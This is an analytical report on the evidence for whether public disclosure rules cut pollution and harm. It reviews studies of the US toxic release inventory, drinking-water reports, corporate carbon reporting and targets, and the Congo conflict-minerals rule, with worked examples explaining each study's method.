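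Refineries also had lower toxic releases, relative to their capacity, in states that had set a numerical goal for reducing the chemicals in the inventory. Bui concluded that if the inventory did make companies clean up, it most probably did so because state and local governments used the data. But she classified states by the policies they had in 1999, several years after most of the releases she studied, so some states may have adopted goals because their industries were already getting cleaner.

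Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, found an even larger fall among makers of printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in electronic devices. Their reported releases fell by more than 96 percent between 1988 and 2003. Some of the dirtiest plants had closed and production was moving to Asia, so some of the pollution had ended or moved abroad. But releases per board also fell about 87 percent, from 0.03 pounds to 0.004, so most of the reduction would have happened even if output had held steady.

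Older rules were again part of the explanation. Circuit-board plants face stricter controls in counties that fail national air-quality standards. Bui and Helgeson estimated that without those controls, toxic releases would have been 125 to 245 percent higher. But the controls cannot explain why plants in the other counties, which had started out much dirtier, made larger cuts in their air releases and had caught up by 2003.

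The evidence on water is also mixed. Releases of chemicals regulated by the Clean Water Act fell by almost 100 percent, which Bui and Helgeson counted in favour of the older rules. But releases of chemicals outside those rules also fell, by 97 percent. These figures alone don't show whether treatment equipment installed for regulated chemicals removed the others too, or whether plants had a separate reason to remove them.

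Pollution fell more in states with a numerical goal, even though these states generally did not penalise companies for missing it. Bui and Helgeson suggest that companies may have expected formal limits if they ignored the goal. They attribute a "significant fraction" of the industry's cuts to disclosure, directly or indirectly, but cannot say how large that fraction is or exactly how disclosure led to the cuts.

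EPA also ran a voluntary programme alongside the inventory. From 1991 it invited more than 7,500 companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The programme relied on the inventory's data, so its effects were partly due to disclosure, but companies that joined were also responding to a direct request from their regulator. When researchers surveyed facilities in the early 1990s, the two most common reasons given for reducing releases were regulatory compliance and employees' health, as Kraft and colleagues note in their paper for EPA.

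None of these studies isolates how much of the national fall in toxic pollution was due to disclosure. The refinery and circuit-board results suggest that disclosure accounted for much less than all of it, and that its share depended on what governments did with the figures.

### Who acted on the figures

For many years the best-known evidence that disclosure worked came from the stock market. Researchers used event studies to test whether a company's shares did worse on a particular day than the market as a whole would predict. Suppose a company's shares usually rise by 1.2 percent when the market rises by 1 percent. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day the pollution figures appear and the company's shares rise by only 0.9 percent, its "abnormal return" is −0.3 percent, which is a loss of $3 million for a company worth $1 billion.

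In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton applied this method to the inventory's first publication, in June 1989, and found that the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Together, the two studies describe a chain in which investors learn about pollution, sell shares in the dirtiest companies, and so give managers a reason to clean up.

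Bui found a statistical fault in the first step. Earlier researchers had treated each company's share price as separate evidence, but the data for every company came out on the same day, when other news could have moved many of the prices together.

An invented example shows how much correlation between companies' returns can matter. Suppose the daily abnormal returns of 100 companies have a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the returns are independent, the standard error of their average is 2/√100, or 0.2 percent. An average fall of 0.5 percent would be two and a half standard errors from zero, which researchers would normally treat as more than chance. But if each pair of companies has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error rises to 2 × √(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 0.66 percent, and the same fall could easily be chance.

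When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, she found no significant abnormal returns, and companies that reported to the inventory were hard to tell apart from those that did not. Her correction covers only one industry, so it weakens the wider result without overturning it. The second step also has a weakness, because companies with very high releases may both alarm investors and have the most cheap ways to cut. Such companies could have cut more than their competitors whatever happened to their share prices.

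A later study also gives reason to doubt that investors were the main force. Anil Doshi, Glen Dowell and Michael Toffel used the expansion of the chemical list as a natural experiment to see which plants improved most after they had to report more chemicals. Toffel and Dowell explain in The Regulatory Review that plants owned by private companies improved more than those owned by publicly traded ones. The opposite would have been more likely if share prices had been the main pressure. Plants also improved more when they were close to their headquarters or to other plants of the same company, perhaps because they could get expert help or because the company cared more about its local reputation. Large plants improved less than small ones in areas with few other businesses, and Toffel and Dowell suggest that a dominant local employer can resist pressure from its neighbours.

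The evidence is divided on whether neighbours reacted at all. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts. *Toxic Assets* (2012), a working paper from the College of William and Mary, looked at house prices after reporting was extended to power plants and other industries in 1998, which suddenly revealed a great deal of pollution. Prices in the affected areas fell by 2 to 3 percent. People may respond to a surprise but ignore an annual update. A fall in house prices doesn't by itself give a factory a reason to cut pollution, and Bui points out that the factory could benefit from cheaper land nearby.

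Disclosure may also have affected where new factories opened. After the inventory showed some counties to be among the dirtiest in the country, fewer polluting plants and more clean ones opened there, according to an analysis of Census Bureau records. The shift was strongest in high-income counties and reversed in low-income ones. Some polluting plants may therefore have opened in poorer counties instead of richer ones.

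Organised groups seem to have mattered more than individual residents. In the study by Kraft and colleagues in the EPA proceedings, the share of a state's population that belonged to conservation groups was the strongest predictor of the ratio of plants that cut releases to plants that increased them. This is only a correlation across 40 states, and states with many conservationists probably differ in other ways. But it fits the idea that someone has to use the data for reporting to reduce pollution.

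By the time EPA announced the 1988 figures, it had already used the inventory to negotiate cuts of 80 percent in toxic air emissions from the 40 worst plants in the country, and it was urging Congress to pass a new Clean Air Act. State governments published the data for their own residents, and some also analysed it. Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp compared the two approaches in *Information Disclosure Policy*. Where states simply published the raw data, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed. The risk fell significantly where states turned the data into reports and analysis.

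Health risk can even rise while the total pounds released fall. Suppose that a pound of chemical B does as much harm as 500 pounds of chemical A. A factory that wants to report a lower total cuts A by 9,000 pounds and replaces it with 30 pounds of B. Its reported releases fall by 8,970 pounds, but the added B does as much harm as 15,000 pounds of A, so its neighbours are worse off. A resident who sees only total pounds would think the factory had improved, while a state toxicologist who weights the chemicals by their danger would notice the problem.

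### Drinking-water reports

A later American disclosure law gave researchers a better comparison. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any breaches of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use less direct methods, such as publishing it in a newspaper. Regulators were already tracking violations, so researchers also had records from before disclosure began, which they lacked for the toxics inventory.

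In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail reports with the change at suppliers that did not. The mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

This is stronger evidence that performance changed than any available for the inventory's first years, but it depends on large and small suppliers otherwise following similar trends. Large suppliers usually have more engineers and money, so they might have improved faster anyway. Violations also depend partly on when and where suppliers take samples.

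Households can rarely choose another water company, so customers could not respond as diners do to a restaurant's hygiene grade. They could complain to the supplier or to local officials, and managers may have wanted to avoid mailing out bad news. The water reports were also easy to understand, because they showed whether the supplier had broken a legal limit. The inventory lists how many pounds of toluene a factory released, but gives readers no simple way to judge whether that is too much.

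## Whether companies that report carbon emissions cut them

Carbon emissions are easier to add up and compare than toxic releases because companies convert each greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Accountants sort emissions into three groups. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, mostly by burning fuel. Scope 2 is what others emit to make the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products. Most research on disclosure looks at Scope 1, so a company can seem to cut emissions by buying a carbon-heavy part that it used to make.

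Researchers also have to choose between measuring total emissions, which warm the planet, and carbon intensity, which is emissions per unit of output or sales. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a cement works emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make 100,000 tonnes of cement one year, and 105,000 tonnes to make 150,000 tonnes of cement the next. Its intensity has fallen by an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, but its total emissions have risen by almost a third.

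### Companies that volunteer

*Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, by Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal, is a study of voluntary reporting that covers more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. CDP publishes the names of the investors who sign its requests for climate data, so the researchers could see which companies had these investors as shareholders. Companies in which these investors held a larger stake were more likely to answer CDP, and companies that answered went on to have lower emissions. The result held when the researchers matched companies that had just started to disclose with similar ones that had not.

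The researchers also found signs that investors used companies' answers. After the highest emitters disclosed, CDP's signatories were more likely to raise the subject with them and held less of their stock. But the researchers concede in IESE Insight's *The power of disclosure to move toward net-zero goals* that a company might cut its emissions and report them as parts of one plan to attract environmentally minded investors. Matching cannot rule this out, because researchers can only pair companies on things they can observe, and they cannot observe managers' plans.

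Requests from customers provide a better test, because a supplier does not choose when its customer joins CDP's supply-chain programme. In *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains*, a preliminary working paper, Deng followed suppliers for five years before and after their first customer joined between 2007 and 2019. These suppliers' Scope 1 emissions fell by 6.9 to 8 percent compared with those of similar suppliers whose customers did not join. Deng counted a supplier as exposed once a customer joined, so the result does not depend on which suppliers chose to answer.

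The fall was larger where more of a supplier's customers took part and where the customers used the data in their decisions. Some customers write the request into contracts, or reward suppliers who answer with longer contracts or cheaper finance. This suggests that disclosure has more effect when the customer asking for it can take business away. However, a customer may join the programme because it has just decided to take climate change seriously, and may also start pressing its suppliers in other ways. CDP also does not verify what suppliers report.

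Other research is less encouraging. *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?* (Matisoff, 2011) compared American power plants whose owners responded to CDP with similar plants whose owners did not. CDP participation was associated with lower carbon intensity but made no difference to total emissions. Matisoff also found that the mandatory reporting schemes some US states had introduced, starting with Wisconsin in 1993, affected neither measure.

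Voluntary reporting seems to work better than compulsory reporting in this case. Matisoff suggests this may be because CDP kept a searchable database and asked companies about their strategy, while the state figures were available only from state energy offices, where they might be incomplete, out of date or not online. But Matisoff concluded that joining CDP reflected changes managers were making in how they handled carbon, which leaves open whether the questionnaire prompted those changes. Power companies also have an unusually strong reason to use less fuel, because they pay for it, so disclosure may add less in their industry than in others.

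Contrary to what CDP's founders hoped, Li, Li and colleagues found in *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance* that companies in developed economies often used voluntary disclosure to mask worsening emissions. In developing economies, they found no link between disclosure and performance. Findings differ even among studies of CDP alone. Tomar (2022), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, notes that Qian and Schaltegger (2017) found that companies cut emissions after they began reporting to CDP, while Bolton and Kacperczyk (2020) found no such effect.

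Tomar's explanation is self-selection, which can bias the results in either direction. Even if the questionnaire changed nothing at any company, a study will find that cuts follow disclosure if many companies in its sample report because they are already making cuts, and the reverse if many report to look responsible while their emissions rise. Results also depend on the measure used, since a study of emissions intensity can find an improvement that a study of total emissions does not.

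Companies that report voluntarily therefore often have lower emissions, but most of the evidence cannot show that reporting is the cause. Deng's study comes closest, and it covers companies whose customers had asked them to report.

### Companies that must report

From October 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange had to state their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) tested what happened next without relying on the figures in those reports. They used the verified emissions that large industrial sites in Europe already had to report to a public register under the European Union's carbon market. They traced each site to its owner and added up the emissions for each company.

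One study compared sites owned by UK-listed companies with sites owned by listed companies from other EU countries. Emissions from the UK-listed companies' sites fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Carbon intensity fell by about 10 percent measured against sales and by 13 percent against the cost of goods sold. The UK-listed companies' profit margins did not change significantly. Companies with many sites, industries and foreign operations made smaller cuts.

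The size of the effect is surprising because so much of the information was already public. Anyone willing to match sites with owners could have worked out a company's Scope 1 emissions within Europe, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies already took part in CDP. Downar and colleagues think the new rule shamed companies publicly by putting one total where shareholders and journalists would see it. Other work they cite gives some support to this explanation. In that work, UK companies that already answered CDP reported larger cuts after 2013 than similar companies outside the mandate.

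The UK law also required companies to report on other environmental matters, and Downar and colleagues cannot rule out that this contributed to the cuts in emissions. They also cannot tell whether companies moved production outside Europe, although they cite research that found no sign of such shifts.

Since 2010, the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required most US facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions. That threshold is about as much as the energy use of 2,200 homes causes. More than 6,200 facilities reported in the first year, and they accounted for about half of US emissions. Most of the manufacturing plants among them had never published their emissions before.

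EPA collected the 2010 figures but did not publish them until January 2012. Tomar could therefore observe US facilities' emissions before publication and compare them with those of Canadian facilities in the same industries, whose emissions had been public for longer. After publication, emissions at the US facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones. Their owners' carbon intensity also fell and capital spending rose, so the facilities did not cut emissions just by producing less. The comparison assumes that nothing else, such as a change in fuel prices, was cutting emissions faster in the United States than in Canada during those years.

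Tomar argues that much of the fall in emissions came from managers comparing their own plants with their competitors', which he calls benchmarking. Plants that ranked among the more carbon-intensive in the 2010 figures, published in 2012, made larger cuts that year. Adding the 2011 rankings, which were not published until 2013, did not improve predictions of the 2012 cuts. If dirty plants had been catching up for other reasons, the newer rankings should have predicted the cuts at least as well. The cuts were also larger at companies that often looked up their competitors' financial filings. In terms of Fung and colleagues' action cycle, both the people who read the information and the people who responded to it worked in the industry.

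According to Janzwood, CDP was built on the idea that "you cannot manage what you don't measure". Tomar's results cast some doubt on whether measuring is enough. He found no significant drop in emissions when facilities first had to measure them and report them to EPA, but he did find a drop after the data were published. He treats this finding as uncertain because he had to estimate emissions for 2008 and 2009 from records of other pollutants.

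Fear of future laws also seems to have played a part. Facilities made larger cuts in states whose senators voted for action on climate change. When a state's senators became more supportive, its facilities cut more, but only once their emissions were public. Tomar found no clear evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. If companies cut emissions partly to avoid a binding rule, then disclosure doesn't deserve all the credit, and it might achieve less in a country where nobody expects a law.

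### Emissions at exempt plants

A reporting threshold gives a company with several plants another way to improve its published figures, which is to shift emissions to plants too small to report. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) looked for this among American power plants. The government had emissions data for these plants long before EPA's programme began, including for those too small to report under it, and the data were public but hard to use.

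Yang and colleagues studied 2,055 power plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. After 2010, plants that had to report their carbon emissions lowered them by about 7 percent per megawatt-hour relative to exempt plants, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour for an average reporting plant. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions from 4 to 10 percent. The reduction was about 10 percent at plants owned by listed companies and 6 percent at the rest. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of shareholder pressure, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

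Many plants made the reduction by changing fuel. Among plants that burned coal or oil, those that had to report were much more likely than exempt ones to switch their main fuel. Gas became cheap in these years, which gave coal plants a good reason to switch whether or not they reported. Yang and colleagues reply that cheap gas should not matter more to a coal plant just above the reporting threshold than to one just below it. But their comparison also included plants further from the threshold, and a very large coal plant may have had different options from a small oil-fired one.

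Yang and colleagues then looked at companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants. At the exempt plants, emissions per megawatt-hour rose by an estimated 25 to 56 percent relative to exempt plants whose owners did not report at all. The average rate across all of a company's plants did not change significantly. They infer that owners were shifting emissions to plants that did not have to report them.

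Here is how that could work for an owner with two plants that both keep producing the same amount of electricity:

| | Output (MWh) | Tonnes per MWh, before | Total tonnes, before | Tonnes per MWh, after | Total tonnes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 0.93 | 93,000 |
| Exempt plant | 14,000 | 1.00 | 14,000 | 1.50 | 21,000 |
| Both | 114,000 | 1.00 | 114,000 | 1.00 | 114,000 |

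A company owns two plants, one that reports its emissions and one that is exempt. It burns cleaner fuel at the reporting plant and dirtier fuel at the exempt one, which still emits less than 25,000 tonnes and so doesn't have to report. EPA's website shows a 7 percent fall in emissions because it doesn't count the exempt plant, but the company as a whole emits as much as before.

The net effect depends heavily on the plants' sizes. If the reporting plant produced 1,000,000 megawatt-hours, a 7 percent cut would save 70,000 tonnes, and the extra 7,000 tonnes at the exempt plant would cancel only a tenth of that. Exempt plants are small by definition, so they cannot take over much of a large coal station's emissions. Yang and colleagues measured emission rates rather than tonnes, so their study does not show how much of the national reduction was cancelled by increases at exempt plants.

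The evidence about whole companies is also thin. About 93 percent of the company observations came from owners with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only around 50 out of 744 for comparison. When the analysis allows for lasting differences between companies, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 percent in a company's average rate to a rise of more than 20 percent, so a modest company-wide improvement is possible. Yang, Muller and Liang are firmer in the later journal version, writing that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

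Rising emission rates at exempt plants could also have exaggerated the original estimate of a 7 percent reduction, because those plants were in the comparison group. When Yang and colleagues removed exempt plants that belonged to reporting companies, the reduction at reporting plants was still 6.4 percent. So the reporting plants seem to have lowered their emission rates, even if rates rose at some of their owners' other plants.

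Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied whole companies under the same programme. They found that these companies improved their carbon intensity more than other companies did, but did not cut their absolute emissions by more. Tomar's 7.9 percent fall was in the emissions of individual facilities, so the two results can both be right if companies grew or emitted more elsewhere.

Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, recommends that governments make reporting rules cover as much as possible. Under the UK rule, companies must report a single total, so a company can't lower its figure by moving emissions between plants that both count towards it. It could still lower the figure by moving high-emission work to a supplier, because the rule did not require companies to report suppliers' emissions, which fall under Scope 3.

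### From disclosure to targets

In 2011 CDP launched Carbon Action, through which investors asked companies in the most polluting industries to set public targets for cutting emissions and to invest in cuts that would pay for themselves. Janzwood describes this as a move from disclosure to action, and it brought CDP back towards its founders' original aims. CDP later helped found the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether a company's target is consistent with international climate goals.

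By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set targets for reducing emissions, and the initiative had approved 1,859 of them as consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, argues that many approved targets still fall short of what is needed and that companies' plans often contain loopholes. It complains that the system rewards companies for announcing ambitious targets, with little scrutiny of whether they meet them.

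The targets for 2020, the first large set to fall due, support the complaint. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used companies' answers to CDP to identify 1,041 companies with a target ending that year. Together they directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, about 5 percent of the world's emissions. The researchers counted a target as "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

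| Outcome of 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A company's climate target can disappear from its reporting. When 2020 came, the Finnish airline Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had meanwhile set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

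A target that disappeared was not necessarily missed. Some companies replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, and on average the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But Jiang and colleagues could check the disappeared targets for total emissions against what the companies later reported, and 63 percent of those targets would have been missed. If the same share applied to all 320 disappeared targets, the number of failures would be about 290 instead of 88, or 28 percent of all the companies. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020.

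In the energy industry, two companies reported missing a target, while about 39 percent stopped reporting on theirs. Companies also stopped reporting on targets more often in countries that required environmental disclosure (34 percent against 22 percent elsewhere), and were less likely to report having met one (57 percent against 71 percent). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may find it safer to drop a target than to admit missing it, or that companies elsewhere may claim success on weaker evidence. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that disclosure laws cause companies to drop their targets. But requiring companies to report their emissions evidently does not ensure that they report whether they met their targets.

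Companies faced few consequences for missing their emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the 88. They found no significant change afterwards in share prices, the tone of media coverage, shareholder proposals on the environment or environmental ratings, except that one ratings agency marked down companies that had missed unambitious targets. Yet companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had both improved when they first announced their targets.

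The three failures that reached the news were those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, which had all admitted them. Two of the articles put the failure in the headline. Relative to the market, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by about 6 percent and FedEx's by about 4 percent in the two weeks or so around publication. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, since other news could have moved the shares, but they suggest that publicity can hurt a company. If so, companies that admit failure may suffer more than those that keep quiet.

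Three academics used CDP's data to work out which promises each company had kept. Journalists and investors had access to much of the same information but mostly did not use it. A target that a company can drop without anyone noticing is not a constraint as this report uses the term, because dropping it has no consequences.

### When investors asked for action

When companies face no penalty for failing to cut the emissions they report, investors can try to impose one by voting against directors or selling their shares. Climate Action 100+, founded in 2017, organises investors to put pressure on about 170 of the highest-emitting companies. In early 2024 it had 700 members with more than $60 trillion in assets, according to Fortune (2024).

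In its first phase, the group asked companies to disclose more so that investors could judge how the companies' business plans would fare under different climate scenarios. In June 2023 it launched a second phase, in which investors would ask companies to carry out plans for meeting their targets. Trellis (2024), a sustainable-business news outlet, described this as a change from companies "just disclosing their emissions and intentions" to showing real progress in cutting emissions.

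On 15 February 2024 the investment arms of JPMorgan Chase and State Street left the investor group Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, moved its membership to its international arm. The three decisions removed nearly $14 trillion in assets from the group, according to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024). The bond manager PIMCO left the same month, and Ballotpedia's *Climate Action 100+* lists Invesco, AllianceBernstein and Allspring among the firms that had left by the end of May.

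State Street blamed the second phase, and its spokesman told S&P Global that the new requirements were inconsistent with its "independent approach to proxy voting and portfolio company engagement". JPMorgan suggested to The Washington Times (2024) that it no longer needed the group because it had built its own team of 40 sustainable-investment specialists. BlackRock also linked its decision to the new strategy, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan, State Street leave biggest climate investor group*, and said its international arm held most of its funds that focus on cutting emissions.

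Climate Action 100+ (2024) replied that it had "always been action-orientated and about more than disclosure". One of its three original requests was that companies reduce their emissions. It argued that asking companies to deal with their climate risks was the natural next step after they had disclosed them. It also said that members decided for themselves how to vote and which companies to approach. Of the companies it targeted, 77 percent had pledged to reach net zero by 2050 and 93 percent had put a board committee in charge of climate risk. Neither figure measures how much the companies had cut their emissions.

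The group describes a sequence that starts with disclosure, and the departures suggest that investors who support the first step may not support the next. But political pressure may also explain the departures, because Republican politicians were attacking such groups at the time. In December 2023, two months before the departures, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street for documents about what it called "collusive agreements". Brad Lander, the New York City comptroller, whose office oversees the city's pension funds, accused the firms of "caving into the demands of right-wing politicians" (NYC Comptroller, 2024). The two explanations are hard to separate, because a joint demand for action probably exposed the firms to more political and legal risk than a joint request for information.

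Most members stayed, and the group said that 60 investors had joined since the second phase began. But a small pension fund counts the same in that figure as a manager of several trillion dollars, even though the large managers hold far more of the votes at company meetings.

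## Whether conflict-minerals reporting reduced violence

In the toxics and carbon schemes, the companies that report usually cause the pollution themselves and can cut it directly. A phone maker that reports on its tin and gold is many steps away from the armed groups that tax mines in eastern Congo. Section 1502 could reduce violence only through a chain of events like this:

1. A company that files with the SEC has to report on where its minerals come from.
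2. It asks its suppliers, who ask their own suppliers, back to the smelters that turn ore into metal.
3. Smelters submit to audits and stop buying ore that pays armed groups.
4. Armed groups lose revenue.
5. They fight less.

Campaign groups pushed for the law on this theory. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025), a hostile opinion article, describes their plan as shaming companies that could not prove their purchases weren't paying for guns. In *Disentangling Conflict and Minerals*, Chaffetz argues that the law rested on a mistaken account of why people in eastern Congo fight. The evidence that disclosure worked as intended is strongest for its effects on companies and gets weaker for effects closer to the mines.

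### What companies found out

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew a random sample of 100 from the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023, so its percentages could be off by up to 10 points. An estimated 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary finding about where their minerals came from, up from 49 percent in 2015. The increase came from companies that found their minerals might have come from Congo or a neighbouring country.

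Tracing the minerals further usually failed. About 94 percent of companies tried, and 62 percent of those could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. For every 100 companies that filed, the results were roughly as follows:

| Result of tracing | Companies |
|---|---|
| Could not tell whether the minerals came from the region | 58 |
| Minerals may have come from the region | 31 |
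| Gave no clear answer | 5 |
| Did not trace | 6 |

No company that traced its minerals ruled out the region as a source. About 14% could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said they had not. These answers deserve some suspicion, because a company that found its minerals had benefited armed groups would find it easier to report that it didn't know.

Most companies start by sending their suppliers a standard questionnaire. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and some electronic components pass back and forth between factories several times. Some distributors refuse to answer because they don't manufacture anything. Other suppliers list the minerals in everything they sell, including products the company never bought. An estimated 43 percent of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers.

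Smelters are a better place to check, because relatively few facilities worldwide process these minerals. Audit programmes publish lists of smelters that meet their standards for responsible buying, and about 79 percent of companies used data from such programmes. One company told the SEC that it had removed every smelter that failed the main programme's standards. But the programmes often withhold the countries a smelter buys from, because smelters treat this as a trade secret. A company can therefore switch to audited smelters and still not know where its tin came from, so the high failure rate in tracing doesn't prove that companies kept buying as before.

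The audits also depend on smelters choosing to take part. Some have withdrawn, and people in the industry told GAO that smelters see little need for an audit when the American rule doesn't cover many of their customers. One of them also thought that companies covered by the rule might be pressing smelters less than before.

### What changed at the mines

Tracing schemes try to follow ore from the mine to the smelter by having workers bag and tag it at mines that inspectors have approved. According to UN investigators whom GAO cites, armed groups had fewer chances to profit at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines as the schemes spread to more of them. A 2020 evaluation found that households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers but did not report feeling safer.

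Smugglers have found ways around the tags. In April 2022 Global Witness, a campaign group, reported that ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, had passed through the most widely used tagging scheme with tags from approved mines. In December 2023 UN investigators reported that checks on these minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province.

Gold is much harder to trace, because it is valuable and easy to carry, melt down and mix. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC rule doesn't cover. Smugglers also avoid the cost of exporting legally, which IMPACT, a non-governmental organisation, estimated in 2021 at 12 or 19 percent of the value of small-scale gold, depending on the province.

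Researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between January 2021 and April 2023. Armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55 percent of the small-scale gold mines and 35 percent of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Tracing is easiest for tin, tantalum and tungsten, so the lower rate could be because tracing helped, but armed groups might have preferred gold anyway. Even the lower rate is a poor result more than a decade after the law.

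An armed group that loses a mine can raise money elsewhere. UN investigators estimated that fees from miners in North Kivu brought armed groups at least $15,000 to $20,000 a month. The rebel group M23 made about $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single crossing into Uganda. Other groups sell timber or kidnap people for ransom.

Experts told GAO that minerals help to sustain the fighting but are not its main cause. Most armed groups form over grievances, which may stem from ethnic tension, weak government or poverty, and neighbouring countries back some of these groups. According to GAO's *Peace and Security in the Congo Has Not Improved with Conflict Minerals* (2024), the experts would not have expected the rule to reduce violence much by itself. Even complete tracing of minerals might therefore have made little difference to the level of violence.

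### Whether violence fell

Violence in eastern Congo was fairly constant from 2004 to 2016, rose steadily until 2021 and then dropped slightly. GAO attributes part of the rise to new armed groups and shifting alliances, so the trend alone is weak evidence about the reporting rule's effect.

GAO's comparison of more and less affected territories is more informative. GAO tracked each territory monthly from July 2004 to December 2022 and controlled for mineral prices, rainfall and recent violence nearby. Its main measure was whether a territory had any violent event in a given month. A count of events would have been more misleading, because it also rises when observers report a larger share of the violence.

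GAO found no overall fall in violence, but found that violence spread in affected territories with small-scale gold mines. Before July 2010, such a territory had a 14.3 percent chance of a violent event in any month. GAO associated the rule with a 69 percent increase in that chance for a territory with the average number of gold mines (about 75). That increase, which has a margin of error from 43 to 95 percent, would raise the chance to about 24 percent.

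The result held when GAO used data only through 2016, before the later surge in violence. It also held when GAO excluded events reported only by a monitoring project launched in 2017, which had greatly increased the number of reports. GAO found no similar spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In one version of the analysis, affected territories with either the fewest or the most of these mines had less violence than those with none.

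GAO used a method called synthetic control for the neighbouring countries. For example, if violence in Zambia before 2010 closely followed 60 percent of the figure for one unaffected country plus 40 percent of the figure for another, researchers could use the same formula to estimate how much violence Zambia would have had after 2010 without the rule. GAO made such estimates for eight neighbours up to August 2015. The differences between actual and estimated violence were similar to those it found for other poor countries that the rule didn't cover, so it concluded that the rule had probably had no effect in the neighbouring countries.

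### What other studies found

Economists had already reported that the law backfired. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, studied the period up to 2012 and found that armed groups became more likely to loot and to attack civilians. Their explanation builds on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit". An armed group that controls a tin mine can tax the miners every week, so it has a reason to keep them safe and working. If buyers stop taking the tin, the group loses that income and may rob nearby villages instead.

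A short-lived disruption could have produced that result. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, added the years 2013 to 2015 and used a larger and more representative set of mining sites. They found that the policy also backfired over this longer period, especially in areas with gold mines, where battles, looting and attacks on civilians increased.

Both studies compared places within Congo, which can hide part of the effect if fighters move between them. In a hypothetical example, the law raises attacks in an affected territory from 20 to 30, and some fighters leave for an unaffected territory, where attacks rise from 10 to 15. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second increase from the first and estimates that the law caused 5 additional attacks, when it actually caused 15.

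*Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) studies Congo together with all the surrounding countries that the law covers. An earlier version of the paper reports no evidence that conflict fell across those countries as a whole. Within Congo, the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016, according to GAO's account of the published study. Bloem also found signs that the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines had fallen by 42 to 51 percent. He suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group.

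The accounting study by Baik and colleagues (2024), *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, is more favourable to the rule. It examines what changed after companies began filing reports in 2014. According to GAO, the study found that conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but more likely in territories with an average number of gold mines.

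These studies have similar findings on gold, despite covering different years and making different comparisons, but their findings differ more on the other three minerals, where tracing is most developed. The most likely explanation is that some armed groups moved to gold, which companies could not trace, much as some power companies seem to have shifted emissions to plants that did not have to report.

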